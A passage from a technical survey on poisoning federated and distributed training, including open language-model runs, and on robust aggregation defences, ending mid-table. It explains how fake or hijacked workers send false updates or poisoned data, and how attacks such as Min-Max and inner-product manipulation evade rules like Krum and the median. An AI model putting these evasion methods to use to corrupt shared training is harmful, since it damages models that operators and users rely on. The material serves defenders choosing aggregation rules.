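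These results show how much the harm depends on who can join the training. They do not refute the earlier experiments, which involved far smaller hostile shares. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe a literature split between attackers who compromise under 1% of real devices and attackers who add more than 10% in fakes. They consider Gboard and Apple's assistant Siri well protected against fakes, and apps built on third-party federated-learning software much less so. An attacker would also have to simulate 100 million phones to equal 10% of Gboard's installations, but only 2,000 for an app with 20,000 users.

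Mozaffari and colleagues also propose an attacker between these extremes, who compromises a few real devices and trains an image generator on their data. The generator then supplies realistic examples to many fake devices, which lack real data. They suggest security cameras and home routers as likely targets, because criminals already sell access to hijacked ones.

Fake accounts are just as useful for poisoning data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. A company that trains on user activity should therefore not assume that each account is a different person.

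### Attackers who see little or never communicate

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents PoisonedFL, an attack that assumes no knowledge of the honest updates or the server's defence. As in *MPAF*, the attacker adds fake workers and sees only the shared model. PoisonedFL pushes the model in the same direction every round and uses each new model to check whether its earlier updates got past the defence. If they did not, the fake workers send smaller updates. Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences on five datasets and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. Keeping the aggregation rule secret is therefore weak protection when workers can see its effects on the shared model.

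An attacker may see more than this in training runs that anyone can join. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged compressed updates with one another, so a hostile participant could have studied what honest participants sent in earlier rounds.

A large group of hijacked devices can also attack without communicating with one another, so operators may not be able to detect it from that traffic. Many attacks on robust rules have the hostile workers share data and agree on a common false update, usually through a central command server that a firewall may detect. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, April 2026) describes an attack that needs no such communication. Each infected device computes an honest update from its own data, then shifts it in a direction fixed in advance. It uses the series of shared models it has received to decide how large the shift should be. Mouri and colleagues tested the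 attack on six datasets and report that it got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

In *XFED*, Mouri and colleagues imagine malware that spreads through malicious apps or a corrupted software update, waits until the phone takes part in federated learning, and then alters what it sends. Removing some of the infected devices would not stop the others. But *XFED* only removes the need for infected devices to coordinate. Mouri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a successful attack needed about 20% of the workers, which is 200,000 devices in a system with a million participants. An attacker would still have to infect those devices, and could use them for more profitable crimes instead. Mouri and colleagues also found that a server with its own small, trusted dataset can limit the damage. They object that a server in federated learning should not hold client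 data, but an operator who can collect examples elsewhere need not accept this objection.

### When one per cent is three machines

An attacker can control a given percentage of participants more easily in a small training run than among a billion phones. The language-model run described in *Agora* used 330 contributed machines, so 1% of them is about three. A single machine is 0.3% of the total, thirty times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for an attacker sending false updates. The attacker would not have to break into any machines, because the project invites strangers to contribute their own.

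Sampling gives less protection here too, because a hostile worker can act in every round if the run always uses every worker's update. The operator of such a run should start with the number of machines one determined person could afford to own or rent, then work out what percentage of the workers that is. For a large consumer app, the cost of getting past the checks on who may join is a more useful starting point.

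### Whether false updates do more harm than false data

Checks on the computation can stop a worker from sending made-up updates, but they do not stop it from correctly computing updates on false data. The safety an operator gains from these checks depends on how much less harm false data can do than made-up updates.

Data poisoning is likely to be weaker than sending malicious updates directly, because a worker can invent updates that no data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, so a data poisoner can never make it 50.

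Farhadkhani and colleagues nevertheless proved that, under certain conditions, false data can achieve the same final result. They studied a form of federated learning in which each user n has a personal model θₙ, trained on the user's data Dₙ, and all the users share a common model ρ. The system minimises

Σ L(θₙ; Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

where L is the loss on a user's own data and R a penalty for straying from the common model. Suppose an attacker can drive ρ to some target by sending false gradients that eventually settle down to a fixed value. The theorem says that there is then also a false dataset that brings ρ as close to that target as the attacker likes. The reverse holds as well.

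The proof replaces the false gradients with a false personal model, because once the gradients have settled, they have the same effect as if the attacker had reported one fixed personal model throughout. The attacker can then generate many examples and label them as that model would. The system guarantees that any user with enough data gets a personal model that fits that data, so honest training on these examples produces the false model.

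Farhadkhani and colleagues add that false data is harder to expose, because the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and prove that the computation was correct. On questions such as which posts count as abusive, the attacker can also claim that the labels are sincere opinions.

The theorem requires each user's loss to be convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training cannot get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally do not. The theorem therefore does not establish that false data can match false updates against a language model or an image classifier trained from scratch. It can still apply when contributors train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, since that amounts to logistic regression. Boudou and colleagues also note that the proof covers only ordinary averaging, not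 robust rules.

For neural networks, the best evidence so far is experimental. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) started from known attacks that send false gradients and searched for images that would produce nearly the same gradients in training. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and a neural network usually has far more parameters. They added new poisoned images to every batch and compared the result with that of sending the false gradients directly.

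Poisoned images making up 1% of each batch caused three of four runs to collapse when training used plain averaging and stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, nobody had previously reduced a neural network to chance-level accuracy with a small share of poisoned data. An earlier attempt needed at least 80% poisoned data and did less damage.

The results were different with Adam, the optimizer used in most large runs. False gradients at 1% still reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, but false images mainly slowed training. Without an attack, the model reached its best accuracy of 67.1% after 4 passes through the data. With 20% of each batch poisoned, it took 17 to 34 passes to reach its best accuracy, which was between 61% and 63%. Such a delay could be expensive in a large run, but the operator would still have a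 working model.

Bouaziz and colleagues describe their attacker as impractical for now. The attacker reads the model's weights at every training step, uses them to make new poison, and has a separate set of images similar to the training data. Someone who posts text on a website and waits months for a crawler to collect it can do none of this.

For a robust rule that averages the most mutually consistent updates, false data and false updates can be compared using the stability penalties that Boudou and colleagues derived. With f hostile workers out of n, the penalty is of order f/(n−f) for false data and, when the hostile share is near one half, √(f/(n−2f)) for false updates. With 15 workers, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1 if 5 are hostile, and about 0.9 and 2.6 if 7 are. Both omit constant factors, so they show how the penalties grow but do not predict a loss of accuracy.

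False updates do more harm than poisoned data here because the workers who send them can react to the honest updates. If two training runs have honest data that differ in a single example, hostile workers who see the honest updates can detect the difference and push the two models in opposite directions. Data poisoners cannot do this because they commit to their examples in advance.

In a small simulation with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that false updates did more harm at every number of hostile workers from one to seven. Their proof does not cover cases where less than a third of the workers are hostile, and how the gap grows in that range is still unknown. Their main bounds, like the equivalence theorem, assume convex losses. They give some further results for non-convex losses and believe the gap persists there, but an operator training a neural network should not use these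 formulas to calculate an expected loss.

The comparison still matters for choosing defences. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a worker show that its update follows from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. The worker could still commit to false data, but it could no longer invent updates or make new poison at every step, which the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues requires.

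## Choosing a rule for combining workers' updates

After estimating how many workers could be hostile, an operator chooses an aggregation rule F. Robust rules stop a single worker from dictating the result, as it can under plain averaging, but most of them have a drawback that applies in every round, even when nobody attacks.

### Eight rules and five workers

Suppose a model has a single parameter. Four honest workers send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth worker sends −20. The honest updates average 1.0, but the mean of all five is −3.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction and more than three times as far as it should.

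The coordinate-wise median sorts the workers' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, which here is 1.0. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It discards the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the rest:

TM = (x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f)

where x₍₁₎ to x₍n₎ are the values in ascending order. With f = 1, the rule drops −20 and 1.1 and returns 0.97. The small error comes from losing an honest value at the top to balance the false one at the bottom. Whatever the fifth worker sends, the result stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

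Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one worker's update and discards all the others. It gives each update gᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to gᵢ

and returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, while 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02 and −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it keeps four, it also returns 1.0. Both rules need more than 2f + 2 workers in their original form. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a version that counts one more neighbour and works whenever fewer than half the workers are hostile.

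The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

GM = the v that minimises ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖

With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.0. With several parameters, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians can differ. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. The geometric median has no exact formula, so the server approximates it in several passes.

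Norm bounding keeps every update but shrinks any that is longer than a threshold τ:

NB = (1/n) Σ gᵢ · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ‖)

With τ = 1.5, the false update of −20 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.5, so the model moves in the right direction at half the proper speed.

Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measures the length from a reference point v instead of from zero. The reference point is normally the previous round's result:

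CC = v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)

If the previous result was 1.0 and τ is again 1.5, this gives 0.7. A good reference point also lets the operator use a smaller radius without shrinking honest updates. With τ = 0.5, the result is 0.9.

| Rule | Result | Server's work | What the operator must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | dn | Every worker is honest |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | dn | Honest majority with similar data |
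| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | dn log n | A limit f on hostile workers, below n/2 |
| Krum | 1.0 | dn² | f, with n > 2f + 2, and similar data |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | dn² | As for Krum, and how many updates to keep |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | dn per pass | Honest majority with similar data |
| Norm bounding | 0.5 | dn | A threshold, and few hostile workers |
| Centred clipping | 0.7 | dn | A radius and a good reference point |

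Here d is the number of parameters, n is the number of workers, and the amount of computation is given up to a constant factor. Krum takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of updates, and each comparison covers every parameter in the model. It makes 190 comparisons for 20 workers and almost 500,000 for 1,000 workers.

### Measuring robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a single number for comparing rules. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if its output is never far from the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates vary. For any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f workers,

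‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the updates from S. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server does not know which workers are honest. A smaller κ means a better rule.

In the five-worker example, the variance of the honest updates is 0.005. The trimmed mean has a squared error of 0.0011, or 0.22 times the variance, while the plain mean has a squared error of 17.64, more than 3,500 times the variance. The coefficient κ must be at least as large as the worst such ratio over all possible inputs, and for the plain mean that ratio has no upper limit.

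Norm bounding with a fixed threshold does not meet the definition either. If all four honest workers sent 1.0, their variance would be zero and a robust rule would have to return exactly 1.0, but norm bounding would still return 0.5. It limits the damage each hostile worker can do but does not recover the honest workers' average.

Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose four workers send 0 and a fifth sends 1. If the fifth is hostile, the honest updates are all 0, with no variance, so the rule must return 0. If one of the other four is hostile instead, the honest updates are three 0s and a 1, with an average of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The rule receives the same five numbers and still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/16, a third of the variance, which equals f/(n − 2f) for f = 1 and n = 5.

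No rule based only on the updates works once half the workers are hostile. Suppose two workers send 0 and two send 1. If the first pair is honest, the rule must return 0, and if the second pair is honest, it must return 1. The input is the same in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. An operator can overcome this limit only with information from outside the updates, such as trusted data on the server.

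Allouah and colleagues also worked out coefficients that the common rules are guaranteed to meet. For 100 workers, their formulas give these values:

| Hostile workers | Lower limit for any rule | Trimmed mean | Krum | Median or geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 6.75 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 2 | 36 | 18 | 36 |

The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee when few workers are hostile. The coefficients for Krum and the two medians stay high even with one hostile worker, and a better proof could not bring them close to zero. For example, if two honest workers send −1 and two send +1, a single hostile worker sending +1 puts +1 in the majority, and all three rules return +1 although the honest average is 0.

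The coefficient also limits how well training can end. For gradient descent with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues proved that after T steps the best model found satisfies

‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

where G² is a limit on how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their data, and C depends on the starting model and the shape of the loss. The gradient is zero when training has nothing left to improve. Longer training shrinks C/T, but 4κG² remains. Boudou and colleagues found that κ affects performance on new data too. Under a stricter version of the definition, their upper limit on the model's sensitivity to a single training example rises with √κ.

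### What robust rules cost when nobody attacks

The median is a good substitute for the mean only when the honest updates cluster evenly around their average. Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple case where they do not, with an odd number of honest workers each sending +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1 no matter how many workers there are.

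This can also happen with real data. Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adjusted so that half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. They spread the data evenly over 16 honest workers, each of which computed its gradient from one example at a time. Most gradients in any round came from the two most common classes, so Krum and the two medians treated the rest as outliers. The model learned only those two classes and reached about 75% accuracy, which is their share of the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited to this accuracy.

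Larger batches solve the problem if every worker draws from the same data, because each update then reflects all the classes, but they do not help if the workers hold different classes. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) tested the second case with 20 honest workers and a less extreme imbalance. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the accuracy of many rules on CIFAR10 with 1,000 workers whose data differed.

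| Rule, with no attacker | CIFAR10 | Imbalanced MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.6% | 98.8% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | not tested |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | not tested |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 89.9% |
| Centred clipping | not tested | 98.8% |

Krum lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by almost 40 points, more than most of the attacks it is meant to stop. It keeps only one update per round, and when workers hold different data, no single update represents them all. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages many updates, and it lost only 0.4 points. Two other rules lost even more than Krum. A majority vote on the sign of each parameter's update reached 35.1% accuracy, and RSA, which penalises differences between workers' models and the shared one, reached 35.6%.

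The mimic attack (Karimireddy and colleagues, 2020) exploits this weakness. All the hostile workers copy one honest worker's update, which gives that worker's data too much weight. No filter can pick out the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update. With five hostile workers out of 25 and different data on each worker, plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy on MNIST and centred clipping reached 91.5%. The geometric median fell to 78.9%, the coordinate-wise median to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%. When all the workers had similar data, every rule stayed above 90%.

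Language models may be especially prone to this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) warn against using the median and Krum for language tasks and imbalanced datasets, where a few rare examples often produce very large gradients. The median largely discards these gradients, which the mean would include. Karimireddy and colleagues think both rules may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches.

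Robust rules can also reduce the benefit of recruiting more workers. Averaging over more honest workers normally reduces the random noise in each step. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* that, for some rules that meet the robustness definition, part of the computation needed to reach a given accuracy does not fall as workers join. The definition allows an error proportional to the variance between individual honest updates, and adding workers does not reduce that variance.

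### The error that different data leaves behind

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, nine treating adults and one treating children, and the operator suspects that one hospital may be hostile. The model should learn from the children's hospital's patients if they are real, but ignore them if an attacker has invented them. The server receives the same ten updates either way and produces the same model, so the result must be wrong in one of the two cases. Training for longer does not help, because the updates can be identical in both cases at every step.

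Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of argument into a lower bound. Let δ be the share of hostile workers and ζ the typical difference between honest workers' gradients. For any rule that ignores the workers' identities, there are training problems on which the remaining gradient is at least of the order of

√δ · ζ

Shi and colleagues took the quality of the rule into account. They showed that for every training method, there is a problem and a rule with coefficient κ that leave a gradient of the order of √κ · ζ. This bound applies to the worst rule with a given coefficient, so a particular rule may do better on a particular problem. They also designed methods that come within a constant factor of the bound for non-convex losses, the kind neural networks have.

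An operator can therefore reduce the error from √κ · ζ towards √δ · ζ by choosing a better rule, but can go below that only by admitting fewer hostile workers, which lowers δ, or giving the workers more similar data, which lowers ζ. Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) also proved that the error can disappear if the differences between workers are mild or if the model has enough parameters to fit all the workers' data. Many neural networks are that large, so the bound may overstate their error.

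### Averaging before aggregating

Two methods mix the updates before the server applies a robust rule, so that each input represents more of the honest workers.

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) propose, shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s and averages each bucket. In the five-worker example with s = 2, the −20 might share a bucket with a 1.0, giving an average of −9.5. The 1.1 and 0.9 average to 1.0, and the remaining 1.0 is alone in its bucket. The median of the three averages is 1.0. Bucketing divides the variance of the honest inputs by s, but one hostile worker can corrupt the average of its whole bucket, so the hostile share can grow by a factor of s. Here it rises from one in five to one in three. The method adds almost no computation and works best when few workers are hostile.

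Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the example, the four updates closest to each honest update are the honest ones, so each honest update becomes 1.0. The false update becomes −4.275, the average of −20, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The trimmed mean is then exactly 1.0 instead of 0.97. The method does not shuffle the updates, so its result does not depend on chance, but the server has to compare every pair of updates, as with Krum.

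Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

For Krum with one hostile worker in 100, mixing lowers the guaranteed coefficient from 6.1 to about 0.6. With ten hostile workers, the coefficient with mixing is 6.9, slightly worse than the 6.75 for Krum alone. The proof therefore shows a clear benefit only when the hostile share is small, and the case for mixing at larger shares depends on experiments.

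Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them hostile, and very different data on each worker. They ran five attacks against each combination, and the table gives the accuracy under the most damaging one. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
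| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing improved every rule's worst result, while bucketing made the geometric median worse. With four hostile workers out of 17, buckets of two can produce nine averages of which four include a hostile worker's update, close to the one-half limit. Trimming four values from each end then leaves only the middle one, so the median and the trimmed mean have the same score after bucketing. Even the best combination lost 19 points. These figures are the highest accuracy each run reached at any step, so the finished models could be less accurate.

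### What the 2025 benchmark found

Researchers usually test a new rule on attacks and datasets they choose themselves, which makes published results hard to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions. They used MNIST and CIFAR10, gave the workers either similar or different data, and had them report either a gradient after each step or an update after several steps of training, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives the model's average accuracy under selected rules across the eight attacks that used false updates.

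| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Mean | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Krum after bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% |

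In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and compares every worker's update with it. The server ignores updates that point the opposite way, rescales the rest to the length of its own, and gives more weight to those closer to its own in direction. Because the comparison relies on the server's data, FLTrust does not need a majority of workers to be honest. It led the benchmark partly because the server's data came from the same distribution as the workers'.

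Divide-and-Conquer finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it. It works on a random sample of the parameters to save computation. FLAME, which was designed against backdoors, groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise.

On MNIST, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median all scored below the plain mean. Averaging is still not safer, because one very large update can ruin an average. Several of the eight attacks keep false updates small or plausible to get past robust rules, and such updates do limited harm to an average. The result shows that a rule with a good theoretical guarantee can perform badly against attacks designed for it. Bucketing came last on both datasets, probably because the benchmark paired it with Krum, which handles the higher share of hostile inputs poorly.

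Almost every defence did worse when workers held different data. When workers sent single gradients on MNIST, accuracy with the median fell from 91.9% on similar data to 52.3% on different data, while accuracy with FLTrust fell from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence is available for workers with different data. Most defences did better against false updates when workers trained for several steps before sending an update.

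The benchmark's ranking of the rules changes for poisoned data, and most of the poisoning attacks it tested were backdoors. On MNIST, the poisoning attacks succeeded on average 29% of the time against Krum and 77% of the time against the plain mean. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend Krum and Multi-Krum against poisoned data, although both rules had weak results against false updates.

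### Newer defences

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that switches between rules during training, because no single rule did best everywhere. The server requires no information about the number of attackers or their method, whereas the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum all require an upper limit on the number of attackers. Yue, Jin and colleagues report that the hybrid resisted attacks even when a substantial share of the updates were poisoned. They then designed an attack, Trapsetter, that steers the model towards nearby parameter values at which it performs badly. It lowered accuracy by 8 to 10% more than earlier attacks, and they warn operators not to regard existing defences as secure.

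*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents CRAFT, a method that looks for evidence of an attack in how an update responds to compression. The server compresses and restores each update, then measures what changed, such as how much detail was lost and how small the file became. Updates whose measurements are far from those of the majority get less weight in a coordinate-wise median. With nine hostile workers out of 25, CRAFT had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 points of the best in the other 11.

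All the workers in that test had similar data, so it is still unclear whether CRAFT can handle the hardest case. The signal was also weaker when workers compressed their updates by keeping only the largest entries, as participants in Covenant-72B did.

### Matching the rule to the run

For a large consumer app with very few hostile devices, norm bounding is the natural first choice. It did not measurably lower accuracy on CIFAR10, needs no estimate of f, and limits each false update's contribution to τ/n. In the production-scale experiments, it protected the model about as well as more elaborate rules. It becomes much weaker as the hostile share grows. In the five-worker example, one hostile worker halved the step. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2022 that deployed federated systems used only the plain mean, which is hard to justify when limiting the length of updates has so little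 downside.

The trimmed mean suits an operator who can put a firm limit on the number of hostile workers in any round. It has the best guarantee of the classic rules when that number is small, and it did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR10 when nobody attacked. Multi-Krum needs the same limit and more computation, but it excludes a suspicious update entirely for that round, while the trimmed mean excludes only the update's extreme values. There is little reason to use Krum itself to lower the risk of degradation, because it reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks.

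If the operator cannot estimate f but knows the workers hold similar data, the coordinate-wise median is a reasonable choice, and did better than the trimmed mean in the benchmark. The geometric median takes more computation but treats each update as a whole. Neither median is a good choice when rare examples matter.

Centred clipping handles rare examples and unequal data much better. It also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, because it can clip each update without comparing it with the others. Its proof covers at most 10% hostile workers and contains a constant of 4,000, so it is little help in predicting the error in practice. The operator also has to match the clipping radius to the variation between honest updates.

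A consortium of hospitals or banks has few workers, and their data differ greatly. With so few workers, comparing every pair of updates is practical, and nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean had the best worst-case result in the tests by Allouah and colleagues. If the members can agree on a small, representative and clean dataset for the server, FLTrust has stronger results in the benchmark. But if the dataset left out one hospital's patients, the server could reject that hospital's honest updates.

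In an open language-model run, the organisers can give all the workers similar text, which removes much of the difficulty caused by differences in their data. Each update may also condense millions of tokens, so the median should be less likely to miss rare examples than it was with single-example batches. But such runs have few workers, and a few rented machines could exceed f, the number of malicious workers the operator planned for. Rescaling updates to a common length, as Covenant-72B did, is a minimum defence that takes little computation. Any of these rules can still let through a small bias in each round, which an attacker can build up over many rounds.

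## Countering small biases that build up over many rounds

A robust aggregation rule rejects or weakens updates that look unusual compared with others in the same round. An attacker can get past it by keeping false updates within the normal spread of honest ones and pushing the model in the same direction every round. Because no single step looks wrong, it is hard to tell afterwards when the attack began.

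### How a small bias adds up

Suppose 50 workers train a model with one parameter. Forty are honest, and their updates scatter around the true gradient with a standard deviation of 1. The other ten each send the true gradient minus 0.5. This value is not suspicious, because about 12 honest workers will typically send values even further below the true gradient.

Under plain averaging, the ten workers shift the result by 10/50 × 0.5 = 0.1 per round. The honest workers' noise moves it by about √40/50 = 0.13, up in some rounds and down in others. An operator looking at one round could not tell the bias from the noise. But over 100 rounds, the bias grows to 100 × 0.1 = 10, while the noise partly cancels and grows only to 0.13 × √100 = 1.3.

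In real training, the honest gradients pull the model back as it moves away from its best point, so the drift stops where that pull equals the bias. The flatter the loss is around the best point, the farther away the model can end up.

Robust rules can make the drift worse. The table shows how far each rule's result shifts per round, calculated for a large group with the same share of hostile workers.

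| Rule | False values half a deviation low | False values below every honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | No limit |
| Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With the small shift, the trimmed mean drops ten honest values from each end and keeps all the false ones, which then make up a third of the remaining values. With the extreme values, it drops all ten false values but also the ten highest honest ones, so the remaining average is too low. The median moves by the same amount either way, because it depends only on how many values lie on each side. The robust rules prevent unlimited damage in a single round, but an attacker can still do harm through small biases that build up over many rounds.

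### How attackers choose the false update

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) puts two well-known attacks into one formula. Every hostile worker sends

ḡ + ζa

where ḡ is an estimate of the true gradient, a is the direction of the push and ζ is its size.

In the first attack, from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, the push is a multiple z of the honest workers' standard deviation in each parameter. The attacker wants the false value to become the median. That requires the f hostile workers, plus s honest ones who happen to lie further out, to form a majority of the n workers:

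s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

z = the largest value for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With 24 hostile workers out of 50, the attacker needs only two honest workers further out than its own and can shift every parameter by 1.75 standard deviations. With ten out of 50, the formula gives a shift of 0.47 standard deviations, close to the half deviation in the example. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates, because the hostile workers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data.

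Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR10 with 51 workers, about a fifth of them hostile, and a shift of one standard deviation. That shift is about twice what their formula allows for this share of hostile workers, but the attack still worked. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6%. The attack removed 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 45% under a version of the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them. Under plain averaging it removed only 28%, which fits the calculation above.

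Krum did worst because it compares whole updates. In a model with d parameters, if each honest update misses the true gradient by about one standard deviation in every parameter, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2d. If a false update is half a deviation from the true gradient in every parameter, its squared distance from each honest update is about 1.25d. It therefore looks more typical than any honest update, and Krum tends to select it. In tests by Baruch and colleagues, corrupting 5% of the workers was enough to cut Krum's accuracy by a third.

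The second attack, inner-product manipulation, comes from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*. They point out that guarantees for robust rules limit the distance between the rule's result and the honest average, whereas training depends on direction. The loss falls only if

⟨true gradient, F(updates)⟩ ≥ 0

meaning that the combined update points at least roughly the same way as the true gradient. Late in training, the true gradient is close to zero, so even a small permitted error can reverse the direction. In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median is −0.1.

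In this attack, the hostile workers send the honest average multiplied by −ε. A large ε works against the median and a small one against Krum, which rejects a long reversed vector but may select a short one. This explains why Krum withstood an earlier test by Blanchard and colleagues, in which the attacker reversed the gradient and scaled it up. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta broke both rules on CIFAR10, but 12 of the 25 workers were hostile in the median test and 11 in the Krum test, close to the most that either rule can tolerate.

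Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, made the choice of false update an optimization problem. Let s be a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, w the model that would result from that round, and w′ the model after the attack. The attacker has to

choose the false updates to maximise sᵀ(w − w′)

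so that every parameter moves as far as possible against its normal direction. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the solution is to send values just beyond the honest range on the wrong side, as in the right-hand column of the table. Against Krum, the attacker searches for the largest reversed step that Krum will still select, and the other hostile workers send nearly identical updates to support it.

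When 20 of 100 workers were hostile and saw only their own honest updates, a neural network's error rate on MNIST rose from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 28% under the median. Random values with the same spread as the honest updates changed the error rate by at most one percentage point. The attack's values against the trimmed mean and the median were further from the average, at three to four standard deviations, and all of them pushed any given parameter in the same direction.

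### Searching for the largest push

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, fixed the direction in which to shift the false update, then searched for the largest shift that would succeed. An attacker who knows the server's rule can run this search against a copy of it. They also designed two attacks for an attacker who doesn't know the rule, which use only the spread of the updates. Min-Max makes the shift as large as possible while keeping the false update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances.

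Under Min-Max, the attacker can shift every parameter by about one full standard deviation if the noise in different parameters is independent. Two honest updates are about 2d apart in squared distance, and a false update shifted by z standard deviations in every parameter is about (1 + z²)d from each honest one. These distances are equal when z is 1, so a false update with that shift is about as far from the honest updates as they are from each other.

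Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 50 workers, ten of them hostile. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier lost under each attack when the attacker could not see the honest workers' updates.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Baruch and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Better of Min-Max and Min-Sum | Search against the known rule |
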